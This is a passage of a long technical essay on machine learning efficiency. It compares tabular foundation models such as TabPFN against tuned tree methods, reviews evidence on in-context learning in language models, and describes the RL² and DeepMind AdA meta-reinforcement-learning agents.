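| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| TabPFN, tuned | 0.952 | 0.968 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 0.752 | 0.872 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 0.822 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to predict categories and 4.8 seconds to predict numbers, using an old consumer graphics card. It also predicted categories better than AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, even after AutoGluon had run for four hours. For numbers, TabPFN needed about five minutes of tuning and averaging to beat AutoGluon's four-hour result. The scoring scale can make small differences look large because it runs from the worst method's score to the best method's score, even when all the methods predict well.

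With half the training rows, TabPFN did about as well as CatBoost with default settings did with all of them. The saving in computation was much larger, because TabPFN was several thousand times faster than four hours of tuning.

The learned procedure isn't just a copy of one standard method. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) compares TabPFN with LASSO, a statistical method for linear relationships in which most inputs don't matter. TabPFN sometimes predicted better even when the data met LASSO's assumptions.

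### Newer versions and rivals

The first version, from *TabPFN* (2022), handled only small tables of categories. Later versions have raised the limits quickly.

| Version | Date | Rows | Input columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 or 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 10 or 11 million |
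| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 or 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), that version also handles 2,000 columns when a table has no more than 100,000 rows. It is faster because it first compresses each row into a single list of numbers, so the comparisons that take the most computation are now between rows instead of cells.

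Several other groups now train similar networks. Google has TabFM, and the French research institute INRIA has TabICLv2, whose code for generating tables is public. The main benchmark for comparing them is *TabArena* (2025), which uses 51 datasets chosen from 1,053. It calculates Elo ratings, as in chess, from each method's wins and losses against the others. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about ten times out of eleven. The figures here come from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), with times in seconds per 1,000 rows.

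| Method | Elo | Fitting | Predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 1.83 | 0.44 |
| TabFM | 1,780 | 17.11 | 7.00 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,565 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| RealMLP, a neural network fitted to each table, tuned and averaged | 1,474 | 2,950.72 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 1,404 | 417.05 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | 1,394 | 1,346.21 | 0.34 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1,355 | 5.88 | 0.02 |

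TabArena is public, but it isn't fully independent of the groups whose models it compares. Five of its seven authors also contributed to TabPFN-3.5, and a sixth is a lead author of TabICLv2. Still, networks from rival groups also beat the tuned trees, so that result doesn't depend on Prior Labs' model.

Some clinical comparisons are less favourable. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports results for eight medical tables. TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small tables such as a diabetes dataset (0.842 to 0.828), but lost on two sets of intensive-care records (0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792). Another comparison, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, reports the finding stated in its title.

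### When the training pays for itself

The 2025 figures allow a rough break-even estimate. Eight graphics cards running for two weeks make 2,688 GPU-hours. If the alternative is four hours of tuning per table, and an hour on one card counts the same as an hour on the eight-core machine that did the tuning, the training pays for itself after

2,688 / 4 ≈ 670 tables

Predicting numbers requires a second network, and so another 670 tables. The estimate also leaves out the trial runs Hollmann and colleagues used to search for good table generator settings.

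The number of tables needed to make up for the training time depends heavily on what the analyst would otherwise have done. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports a training time of 24.5 days, or 588 hours, on one H100, a data-centre GPU. By the TabArena timings, tuning CatBoost on a table of 1,000 rows takes about 22 minutes, which puts break-even at about 1,570 such tables. With default settings, CatBoost takes about six seconds, and break-even rises to about 414,000 tables. Tuning raises CatBoost's rating by only 39 points, so most of the computation saved in the first comparison would have improved accuracy little. TabICLv2 is more accurate than CatBoost with or without tuning.

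These estimates treat hours on very different machines as equal, so only their rough size is meaningful. Prior Labs counts more than three million downloads of the TabPFN software. Automatic installations probably inflate that number, but users have almost certainly analysed more than 670 tables in total. Newer versions probably took more computation to train, since TabPFN-3.5 has about 30 times as many weights as the 2025 network for predicting categories.

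TabPFN's training tables are synthetic, so they count as computation rather than outside data. The outer loop needed no real tables except the datasets that Hollmann and colleagues used to choose settings, so any saving in data starts with the first table a user analyses.

TabPFN's slow predictions can offset some of the computation it saves. With 10,000 known rows and 10 columns, the 2025 version took 0.2 seconds to make one prediction, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. At that rate, a bank checking payments one at a time would use up the four hours saved on tuning after about 72,000 predictions. TabPFN-3 stores its computations on the known rows, which cuts the time to between 0.1 and 3 milliseconds per row in batches of 100 on an H100. Users can also train a small conventional model to imitate TabPFN's predictions on their table, which is faster still but slightly less accurate.

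### What the generator leaves out

If the generator never produces a certain kind of relationship, that relationship has a prior probability of zero, and even an ideal Bayesian predictor would still give it zero probability however many rows it received. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with values that rise and fall rapidly. Prior Labs added better wave functions to the generator, and TabPFN-3 could handle such values. Prior Labs also added relationships that depend on location, data that change over time, and tasks in which the new rows lie outside the range of the known ones.

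*Beyond IID* (2026) tests 11 methods on 142 datasets and shows a broader weakness in pretrained networks, including TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. These networks did best on small tables and on those where the new rows resemble the known ones. Tuned conventional models did better on very large tables and on grouped data, where the new rows come from a source, such as a hospital, that isn't among the known rows. Prior Labs then changed the generator to produce more grouped tables. TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first overall on the same benchmark and matches the best conventional models on grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows. When larger tables are included, tuned neural networks still lead on grouped data and on predicting later rows from earlier ones.

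In each case people found the gap, changed the generator and trained a new network. Qu and colleagues' network did much worse when they trained it on tables from an older generator. They had designed the new generator mostly from general principles, because testing every choice would have been impractical. A lot of TabPFN's efficiency therefore comes from human knowledge of what real tables are like. Training on real tables could reduce this dependence, and Qu and colleagues cite TabDPT, which was trained that way, as competitive.

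### Learning or a stored procedure

*What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) observes that "fitting" TabPFN to a table only stores the table. The network then applies the same computation to it as to any other. TabPFN-3's last step in predicting a category is even a kind of lookup. It compares the new row with every known row and computes

Σ *αᵢ* *yᵢ*

where *yᵢ* is the answer in a known row and *αᵢ* is a weight that grows with the similarity between the two rows. This is close to the sum that von Oswald and colleagues found in their single attention layer, except that TabPFN-3 compares rows only after many layers have processed them.

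TabPFN reuses a procedure stored during training, which could be taken to mean that all its learning happened then. But CatBoost also runs the same program on every table. People wrote CatBoost's procedure and gradient descent found TabPFN's, but both predict better when given more rows. The adaptation claim depends on this improvement, how few resources it takes, and whether the task is new.

TabPFN does well on all of these for many real tables. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies it to energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants, possibly for the first time. TabPFN had not trained on any chemistry, yet it made its predictions in a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost. This supports the adaptation claim more strongly than the experiments with linear functions do, because the designers didn't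 choose the test problems from the same family as the training problems. However, the evidence only covers tasks that take the form of a table with one column to predict.

The distinction matters more when the stored procedure suits a table badly, because TabPFN can't detect the mismatch and develop a better procedure, however many such tables it receives. It also fails the test for the accumulation claim, because analysing 49 related tables for a hospital doesn't help it analyse the fiftieth. Hollmann and colleagues improved predictions on one set of wave-shaped curves by first training the network further on similar curves, but that was ordinary gradient descent, which someone has to set up and run.

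TabPFN also doesn't take into account what the columns mean. A doctor who sees columns for age and blood pressure already expects them to rise together, whereas the 2025 version receives only two lists of numbers. When a table has just a few rows, that kind of knowledge could help more than training on 130 million invented tables.

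## Language models that learn from their prompt

Unlike TabPFN, a language model can use a table's column names, because it has trained on a lot of text about the things they describe. If a user types in a few rows and leaves the last answer blank, the model will usually fill in something sensible without any change to its weights. It can also continue a list that pairs English words with their French translations, or try to follow the rules of a newly invented game.

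A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. The first developers of large language models trained them to predict the next token, and the ability to learn from prompts came as a by-product. Language models are therefore a more surprising case than TabPFN, whose designers generated millions of small learning problems to train it. Language models are also harder to judge, because it is difficult to establish what their trillions of tokens of training text contained.

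### Why predicting text rewards learning

A model could predict text fairly well from general knowledge of which words tend to follow which, but long documents also contain patterns of their own. A novel introduces its characters and then uses their names for hundreds of pages, and a program defines a variable before using it. A model that picks up these patterns early in a document has a lower loss on the rest of it.

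Suppose a story introduces a Dr Vesk, whose name occurs in no other document. At the first mention, the model might give the name a probability of 1 in 50,000, for a loss of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. If it gives the name a probability of one half the next time "Dr" appears, the loss falls to 1 bit. Facts stored from other documents can't produce this reduction, so gradient descent favours weights that look up what came after "Dr" earlier in the story. The lookup has to work for any name, since the next document has different ones. In this respect, each document resembles one of the invented problems that Garg and colleagues generated afresh for every prompt.

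*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured this ability by comparing a model's average loss on the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. It studied 34 transformers and found that, in every model with more than one layer, most of the ability appeared during a short period early in training. A particular circuit formed at the same time. This circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. Each attention layer has several heads, which compare tokens in different ways. An example input is "Dr Vesk smiled. Dr", with each word as one token.

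1. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it. "Vesk" now carries the information that it followed "Dr".
2. At the second "Dr", the other head searches for an earlier token that followed "Dr", and finds "Vesk".
3. This head then raises the probability that "Vesk" comes next.

The second head is an induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, even random pairs that never occurred together in training, so it stores a procedure rather than particular facts. The circuit that Gibson and colleagues found in their Markov-chain networks is very similar, but it also counts how often each symbol came next.

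Copying a name is a very simple kind of learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models match tokens that are merely similar, and that this looser matching accounts for most of what they learn in context. Switching off the induction heads in small models greatly reduced this learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later test on made-up token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted at chance level, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to learn the sequences.

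Longer contexts may make the circuit develop more slowly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simplified task, the training time needed grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would make training take about four times as long.

### From a few examples to thousands

In-context learning became widely known in 2020, when Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They put a few solved examples of a task in the prompt, followed by a new case to solve, a method known as few-shot prompting. GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition in their test and about 80% of the three-digit ones, but only about 10% of those with five digits. The next largest model in their series, with 13 billion weights, solved roughly half of the two-digit problems. Across many tasks,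 the benefit of examples in the prompt grew with model size. Training that used more computation (the outer loop) had produced better learning from the prompt (the inner loop), although nobody had designed either loop for that purpose.

Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for the three-digit additions used to test it and found fewer than 1% of them. The model was therefore probably not reciting stored answers, though its training text certainly contained other sums. They defined in-context learning as using knowledge from pretraining to infer and perform a new task from its context alone, according to *Nested Learning* (2025). This definition allows for both stored knowledge and new learning, and researchers have argued ever since about how much each contributes.

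GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, which limited it to a few dozen short examples. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) explains that later models with room for 128,000 tokens or more let researchers try hundreds or thousands. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that this "many-shot" prompting did substantially better than prompting with a few examples on a variety of tasks. The adaptation claim predicts this kind of continued improvement if the task is new to the model.

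### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is an Indonesian language with about 200 speakers. Its first full grammar appeared in 2022, and the language was almost certainly absent from language models' training text. Tanzer and colleagues used it to test whether a model can learn to translate from a 500-page grammar, a word list and some example sentences. They scored translations using chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. According to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), Tanzer and colleagues' system scored 45.8 from English into Kalamang, and a linguist who learned from the same material scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could hold the whole book in its context, scored 59.1.

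In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) were cautious about this apparent case of a machine learning a language from one book at least as well as a person. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the linguist may have kept learning from them during the test. Aycock and colleagues also suspected that the model was using little of the grammar. To check, they separated the book's example sentences from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model. They measured the results with chrF++, which also takes some account of word order, so their scores aren't comparable with the figures above.

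| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole grammar book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The same sentences, neatly laid out with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Sentences that share words with the one to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

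The explanations make up four fifths of the book but gave the model almost no benefit beyond the examples. The model translated into Kalamang worse with the explanations than with a plain word list. Its scores depended closely on how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt. It scored three times as high with the book as without it, but most of what it learned was vocabulary, and it may have found much of that by the kind of matching that induction heads do.

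Further training on the same material worked about as well as learning from the prompt, so prompting wasn't clearly more sample-efficient in this test. Aycock and colleagues trained NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's 1,239 example sentences for an hour on one GPU. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, compared with 26.6 for Gemini with the same sentences in its prompt. Gemini did better translating from Kalamang, with 33.1 to NLLB's 28.6. NLLB had already trained on many other languages, so both systems relied on extensive earlier training.

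A book for linguists is also a poor test of whether models can use explanations at all. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, invented languages by systematically disguising Latin and French, then described their grammar in the prompt. Models learned measurably from the explanations, but less well as the grammar grew more complex. In the Kalamang experiments, Gemini was also better at judging which of two sentences was grammatical when the prompt added a standardised description of the language's features, such as its word order, to the book's examples. So current evidence suggests models can learn from stated rules, though they make much better use of examples.

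### Selecting a skill or learning one

GPT-3 had probably practised addition during pretraining, so the examples in the prompt may only have indicated which of its skills to use. Xie and colleagues developed this idea into a theory in 2021. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to infer the underlying topic or purpose of a document, and it uses the examples in a prompt to make the same kind of inference. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proved that a model trained on a mixture of tasks can efficiently pick out the right one from a prompt. The paper describes this as identifying a task more than learning it.

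Identifying a task can take very few examples. If a model has 1,024 equally likely skills and each example rules out half of those remaining, it needs log₂ 1,024 = 10 examples, and with about a million skills it would need only 20. More examples don't help if none of the stored skills is the right one.

An experiment by Min and colleagues in 2022 gave the objection strong support. A typical prompt shows a few film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a new review to classify. Min and colleagues assigned the example labels at random and found that accuracy usually fell only slightly, even for GPT-3. Random labels have no relation to the reviews, so the models couldn't have learned to classify reviews from these examples. They must already have been able to do it, and the examples mainly showed them the format and the possible answers.

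The same experiment would turn out differently with Kalamang, because the model has no stored knowledge of the language to fall back on. Random pairings of Kalamang and English words would ruin its translations. Models can also learn from examples that contradict their training. When Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in 2023, so that "negative" marked the favourable reviews, small models kept to the usual meanings while the largest ones tended to follow the reversal. Agarwal and colleagues found that giving a model a large number of examples could also override its earlier associations.

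*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) defends the view that models learn new patterns in use. It shows that the context affects part of a transformer in the same way as a temporary change to its weights would. This weakens the argument that in-context learning isn't real learning because the weights stay fixed, but such a change could just as well switch on an old skill as create a new one. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) takes the middle position that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm.

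The disagreement is partly about the words "select" and "learn". TabPFN also "selects" among causal models, but among so many that the result is hard to distinguish from learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) covers both possibilities by stating that pretraining learns a family of procedures and the prompt "selects or instantiates one of them". For the adaptation claim, it matters more whether a model that starts badly on an unfamiliar task gets much better as it receives more examples.

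de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested this on a large scale. He generated strings of symbols for nine tasks, most of them in unfamiliar alphabets, so that models would have to learn from the examples. Eight were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a string has an even number of zeros. He gave four language models from 2023 and 2024 between 0 and 100 examples, under several kinds of instruction, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each. Because he deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, a model that had fully learned a task would score 95%. The table shows the best average across models for some of the tasks, and the best of three conventional methods, such as a decision tree.

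| Task | Language models | Examples in the prompt | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain a fixed pattern? | 94% | 50 | 87% |
| Do these purchases leave this balance? | 81% | 10 | 84% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 100 | 95% |
| Do these operations produce this stack of symbols? | 73% | 50 | 72% |
| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 61% | 100 | 72% |
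| What balance do these purchases leave? | 16% | 5 | not tested |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, and on most tasks it peaked at 50 or 100. This fits learning better than quick identification of a known task. When De Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, scores started very low, but with enough examples they came close to those with proper instructions. The models were therefore getting most of their information from the examples. However, results differed greatly between closely related tasks, and the models hardly improved at calculating a balance however many examples they had. Accuracy also fell when the test strings came from a different distribution than the examples, most of all when the prompt told the model to reason in steps. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but a weak one.

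De Wynter's standard is strict because it requires a learner to do well on any distribution of inputs. When the distribution changed, the conventional methods also got worse on every task except counting zeros. They trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models had at most 100, so the similar scores in the table suggest that the language models' sample efficiency is fairly good. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. He expects them to do better but to keep some of the same weaknesses.

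Language models have done much worse on ordinary tables. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) compares the language model Qwen with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On a dataset called sylvine, Qwen's accuracy was 61% with 8 example rows and 60% with 512, while the forest's rose from 60% to 91%. A version of Qwen trained further on invented tables, much like TabPFN's, improved from 56% to 84% with the same increase in rows. On another dataset, that version improved only from 47% to 53%, while the forest again reached 91%. Pretraining on text had evidently not produced a general-purpose learner, and the further training largely made up for this on sylvine but helped little on the second dataset.

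Training that improves selection may even harm learning. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) studied heavy-tailed training data, in which unusual tasks appear relatively often. Their theory and experiments indicate that such data make a model better at finding the right known task when conditions change, but worse at generalising, especially from few examples.

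### New combinations of familiar parts

Much practical work lies between these extremes. A programmer learning a new language already knows what a loop is and only has to learn how to write one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on five deliberately awkward languages. Brainfuck, for example, has eight one-character commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing the numbers in them. The public code site GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

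The test consists of 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. The best models solved all of them in Python. No model solved more than five in any of the five unfamiliar languages with that language's full documentation in the prompt. Three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. When models were allowed up to five attempts at each problem and received the errors from running each attempt, the best score was nine out of 80.

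These results suggest that models can barely learn a programming language from its manual. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported much higher scores for four of the languages. The models ran as agents that could edit files, test programs any number of times and submit three answers to each problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck show how much the conditions matter.

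| Conditions for GPT-5.4 | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Up to five attempts with error messages | 5 |
| Agent that must write Brainfuck itself | 29 |
| Agent that may use other languages | 79 |

The last gain came from the agents writing Python programs that produced Brainfuck code, which nobody had suggested to them. In one case, Opus wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. Python let the agent name memory cells and reuse working code, while in Brainfuck it had to track every position itself. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well.

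This is an impressive recombination of skills, but it partly avoids learning Brainfuck. The 29 problems that GPT-5.4 solved directly are better evidence of learning, since it had solved only two from the documentation. They are still an imperfect measure, because the agent had many more attempts and the model's training data included some Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues also didn't measure whether later problems took fewer attempts than earlier ones, although the agents kept helper programs and reused them during a session.

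Explaining the strategy to weaker models wasn't enough for them to use it. Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems both with and without a written summary of the strategy. A library of working Python helpers, which contained no solutions, raised its score to 64, but raised the even smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. As with Kalamang, usable material helped more than explanation, but the model needed enough skill to use it.

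Letting an agent explore can also work better than changing its weights. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that learned Cangjie, a recent programming language, by consulting documentation and testing its own code. This approach clearly outperformed both further training and simple retrieval of relevant passages. It depends on good documentation and useful error messages, so it would not transfer easily to work where feedback is slow or vague.

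### Rules that appear nowhere in training

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models learn from wholly new material, invented for the test. Experts wrote 500 sets of material, including the laws of a fictional country, manuals for invented products and altered scientific definitions. Each set took about 20 hours to prepare, and together they supported 1,899 tasks. A model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the material. With it, the ten models in the study solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

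These figures are low partly because the scoring is strict. Tasks had 16.6 criteria on average, and a solution that missed even one counted as a failure. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Many failures had little to do with learning, since more than a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke instructions about format. But over half of its failed answers ignored something relevant in the material, and over 60% misapplied the material. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

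The differences between kinds of task are more informative than the overall score. Some tasks stated the rules, as a legal code does, and the models only had to apply them. In others, the models had to work out the rules from experimental data or a simulated environment, and they solved only 11.8% of these. GPT-5.1 scored 31.1% on experimental data but 16.8% on observational records. Results also varied more between repeated runs. People often have to work out rules that nobody has written down, and the unfamiliar games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark test this ability more directly.

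*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the difficulty. The researchers gave words new meanings in the prompt and examined the internal activity of models whose weights are public. The models had often formed a representation of the new meanings but failed to use it in their predictions. The strongest commercial reasoning models also couldn't reliably apply new patterns from the prompt, though the researchers couldn't examine their internal activity. If this explanation is right, better training might help models use what they already learn from the prompt.

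The evidence for the adaptation claim is uneven across types of task. On familiar tasks, a few examples often work very well, but the model may learn nothing from them. On new combinations of familiar parts, models do improve, sometimes rapidly, particularly when an agent can test its work. On tasks with new rules, models score close to zero without the material in the prompt, so their higher scores with it show that they do learn. But they learn unreliably, and least well when they have to discover the rules themselves.

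### What a long prompt costs

A model can learn from thousands of examples in its prompt, but the benefit of adding more wears off. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports experiments with up to a million tokens of material for translating into Javanese and Sundanese. The gains levelled off quickly, and quality sometimes fell as the prompt approached the maximum length. Every model that Dou and colleagues tested did worse on longer inputs. Harder material may account for some of this decline, but the researchers also saw models lose track of details in long texts.

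The wording of a prompt matters most when it contains few examples. With only two examples and no instructions, de Wynter's models sometimes failed to produce an answer in a usable form, and average accuracy on several tasks was near 20%. With 50 or 100 examples, the differences between kinds of instruction mostly shrank, and changing the order of the examples had little effect. A user can therefore supply more examples instead of wording the prompt carefully, but that doesn't help if the aim is to learn from few examples.

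Longer prompts also take more computation. In a standard attention layer, each head compares every token with all the earlier ones, so *n* tokens require about *n*²/2 comparisons. The Kalamang grammar, at 99,600 tokens, requires about 5 billion comparisons per head. The 800 tokens of well-chosen sentences require about 320,000, and they produced better translations into Kalamang. The rest of the network's computation grows in proportion to length, so it is about 125 times as much for the grammar as for the sentences. Some newer models skip some of the attention comparisons.

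A provider can store the results of reading a long prompt and reuse them for many questions, but the model must still use everything stored to process each new token. Without the stored results, the model has to read the material again in every session, which adds to *c* in the break-even sum. For one Kalamang sentence, learning from the prompt takes less computation because it avoids an hour of training. Someone with thousands of sentences to translate could do better with the small NLLB model, which needs that hour only once.

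## AdA: an agent trained to adapt to new tasks

Language models learn least reliably when they have to discover a task's rules themselves. The examples in a prompt usually come from someone who already knows the answers, but an agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to get its own evidence by acting. In 2023, DeepMind trained an agent called AdA specifically to do this. After the equivalent of centuries of practice in simulated worlds, AdA could work out the hidden rules of a new task in a few short attempts, improving about as quickly as human players. But all its tests took place in the simulator it had trained in, so it's unclear how much of this ability would carry over to anything else.

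### Why rewarding the total leads to exploration

AdA builds on a method called RL². In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues applied the method to a network with an internal memory. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues published much the same idea in the same month in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016).

1. A program draws a new task.
2. The agent makes several attempts at it. At every step, the network receives its last action and the resulting reward, and its memory carries over from one attempt to the next.
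3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase the total reward from all the attempts.
4. The program clears the memory and draws another task.

Hochreiter and colleagues' network received the correct answer after each prediction, but an RL² agent receives feedback only on how well its choice worked, so it also has to learn which choices are worth trying.

The simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. Suppose that machine A always pays one coin 60% of the time. Machine B either pays a coin on every pull or never pays, with equal probability, and this changes from task to task. With only one pull, the agent should choose A, which pays 0.6 coins on average to B's 0.5. With ten pulls, staying with A earns 6 coins on average. Trying B first earns 10 coins if B pays. If it doesn't, the agent returns to A for the other nine pulls and earns 9 × 0.6 =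 5.4. The average is

(10 + 5.4) / 2 = 7.7

Because training rewards the total, it favours weights that make the agent try B once, store the result in memory and act on it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says of RL² in general that an agent that explores early can use what it finds in all the remaining attempts.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandits with random payout probabilities, using 100 pulls on each, or 2 million in total. They then fixed its weights and tested it on new bandits, where it lost less reward than two standard hand-designed methods but more than the Gittins index, a method with strong guarantees for such problems. The published result averages the best five of 100 versions trained with different settings, so the whole search took about 200 million pulls.

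In another of their experiments, the agent had to give up some immediate reward to gain information. Each round allowed five pulls on a set of 11 arms. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, and one, whose position changed each round, gave 5. The last arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. The trained agent pulled the last arm once and used its other four pulls on the arm that gave 5, for an average total of 20.55. Searching the other arms one by one would average 11.

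RL² worked less well over long periods. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues' agent earned 439, compared with 464 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it matched the index, so the network was capable of the better strategy but reinforcement learning hadn't found it. The pattern was similar in randomly generated worlds with ten states and five actions. With ten attempts per world, RL² earned 156 and the best hand-designed method earned 150, but with 100 attempts, RL² earned 1,914 and the best hand-designed method earned 1,974.

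### A simulator with hidden rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applies this approach in XLand, a three-dimensional simulator that AdA sees from a first-person view. Each task has a landscape, some coloured objects, a goal and a set of rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The simulator can hide some or all of the rules from the player. More than 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible.

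In one task, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that the player needs. The player can only discover these rules by experimenting. The world resets after 10 to 40 seconds, but the player remembers what happened, so even a ruined attempt provides useful information.

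### How DeepMind trained AdA

AdA made between one and six attempts at each training task and received reward for all of them. Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to learn much from, so DeepMind used an automatic curriculum that kept an archive of 1,000 suitable tasks. The curriculum relied on AdA's forecasts of its own future reward. If *v* is the forecast at one step, *r* the reward that follows and *v*′ the forecast at the next step, the error is

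|*r* + *γv*′ − *v*|

where *γ* is slightly below 1 and gives later reward less weight. Large errors on the last attempt suggest that AdA hasn't mastered a task even after practising it. Errors on earlier attempts are less informative, because AdA is still exploring.

Four times out of five, the program drew a task from a pool of 25 billion and measured these errors on it. If they were larger than those of the archived task with the smallest errors, the new task replaced it. The rest of the time, AdA trained on a task from the archive. The archived tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although nobody had ranked them by difficulty.

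AdA's memory is a transformer that can draw on about 1,800 earlier steps, enough for six attempts of the maximum length. DeepMind also tried the older kind of memory network that RL² used, but it couldn't adapt to XLand's tasks. Adding attention to that network recovered most of the transformer's performance.

Large transformers were hard to train from scratch. After 22 billion steps, one with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million. DeepMind solved this with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. The large network spent its first 4 billion steps imitating a small one that was already trained, then clearly overtook it. Distillation helped even when both networks were the same size and the total experience was equal. DeepMind suspects that a network's earliest training leaves it with poor internal representations, which a fresh network can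 avoid. BBF deals with a similar problem by periodically scrambling its weights.

The main version of AdA had 353 million weights. It trained for 100 billion steps, after its teacher had trained for 25 billion, and the two runs took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips. The agent makes 7.5 decisions per simulated second, so if each step is one decision, the two runs together amount to more than 500 years of play.

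### Minutes of practice, compared with people

DeepMind tested AdA, with its weights fixed, on 1,000 tasks it hadn't seen in training. AdA improved on more than 80% of them when it had more attempts. The largest gain came between the first attempt and the second, but AdA was still improving at 13 attempts, which together take less than nine minutes. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained with only one attempt per task, so training for adaptation didn't make them worse.

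To compare AdA with people, DeepMind designed 30 tasks by hand and recruited 100 players, who first practised on 23 other tasks. Each player had between one and eight attempts at a task. The median scores of people and AdA both rose with the number of attempts, and AdA's rose at least as steeply. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so DeepMind also scaled the players' scores to the players' best result and AdA's scores to AdA's best. This allows a fairer comparison of how quickly people and AdA improved, but not of how skilled they became.

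The median also doesn't show how results differed between tasks. In one task, the player had to get two objects close together, but lifting or touching them destroyed them. People solved the task by pushing them with a third object, but AdA didn't solve it. AdA did better than people on a task that required handling eight objects delicately on a high plateau, where people probably struggled with the controls.

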